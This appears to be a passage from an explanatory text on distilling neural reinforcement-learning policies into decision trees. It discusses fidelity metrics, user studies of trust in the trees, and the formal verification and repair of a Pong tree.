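Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 participants, who saw a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action it would choose in four states. The researchers measured the participants' accuracy and speed, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

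One question gives feature 12 as 6,892.513, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 2 as 6,187.522. The tree in the earlier Atari paper checks whether these are at most 14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608, respectively. They all are, so the answer is action 7. A participant can answer correctly without knowing anything about Ms. Pac-Man or what the features mean.

The study seems to have used this older tree. Qian and colleagues write that the questions are based on their new tree, but the new tree checks feature 13 first, and none of the questions gives a value for that feature. If the study did use the older tree, the participants' answers and trust ratings concern a tree fitted to 36 boundary states rather than one produced by ReShap.

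The paper concludes that ReShap preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". However, the researchers marked participants' answers against the tree's output rather than the network's. Even perfect scores would therefore show only that people can follow a short tree, not whether it helps them predict the network. The study also had no comparison group with a different explanation.

The task follows a protocol that Kohler and colleagues proposed in 2025. To compare the interpretability of policies without recruiting people each time, they convert neural policies into small programs and use running time and program size as rough measures of how easily a person could work out an action. They found that the results broadly agree with user studies, and that no single kind of policy gives the best balance of readability and return on every task.

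These measures make it easy to compare many copies, but they cover only part of what makes a policy understandable. A short tree that tests "feature 12" could get the same rating as one that tests the distance to a pedestrian. The measures also assess only the copy, so a very readable program could score well while misrepresenting the network it came from.

### A copy that agrees in 98% of states

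Suppose a neural policy drives the braking car through 10,000 recorded states. It coasts in the 9,800 where the road is empty and brakes in the 200 where a pedestrian is stepping out. A copy that always coasts has a fidelity of 98%, but it would hit people. A copy that brakes for every pedestrian and also in 200 of the empty-road states has the same fidelity, but its mistakes would only annoy the passengers.

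Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting fidelity separately for each action, or by weighting states as VIPER does. With the earlier weights of 1 for an empty road and 100 for a pedestrian, weighted fidelity is 33% for the copy that always coasts and 99% for the cautious copy.

Weighting does not help with states that are missing from the recordings. In the example of the two sensors that always agree, the network uses only sensor 1, but a tree fitted to its behaviour could test sensor 2 instead. That tree would have 100% fidelity and the same return as the network. An engineer who read the tree would protect sensor 2, and the car would no longer brake for pedestrians if sensor 1 failed.

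VIPER's Pong tree and the network it copied both scored perfectly, but possibly for different reasons. The network received images of the whole screen, including the opponent's paddle, while the tree received only numbers describing the ball and the agent's own paddle. The network could have learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, as the neural agents in the previous section did, but Bastani and colleagues did not test for this. If it did, the tree would not reveal that fault.

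### Using the copy instead of the network

If the tree controls the agent, it no longer has to match the network, which served only to train it. The tree is then an intrinsically interpretable policy, like those that other researchers train directly. Bastani and colleagues intended VIPER to be used this way because they wanted policies that a computer could check for safety, and trees are much easier to check than neural networks.

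In a simplified version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a neural policy kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games, and so did a 31-node decision tree trained to copy it. A program that searches for violations of a logical rule then checked the tree against every starting state in a defined range. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree can move the paddle back and forth and miss the ball.

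The neural policy did not fail in the same situation, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures. The tree would therefore have been a wrong explanation of the network in this case, and 50 perfect games had not revealed the difference. But people could locate and repair the fault in the tree. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top to choose a safer action in that region, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses from any of the starting states it covers.

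Using the copy instead of the original policy has drawbacks. The LunarLander trees earned much lower returns, and a tree with thousands of nodes may be checkable by computer but too large for a person to read. ReShap's Atari trees also need the neural network that computes their features, so the agent would still be only partly readable.

If a neural policy was driving when a car hit someone, investigators can't explain the accident with a decision tree that copies the policy, because the tree wasn't controlling the car. They can still use the tree to decide what to test. If the tree brakes only when a pedestrian is within ten metres, they can give the policy the same scene with the pedestrian at nine metres and at eleven, and see whether its action changes.
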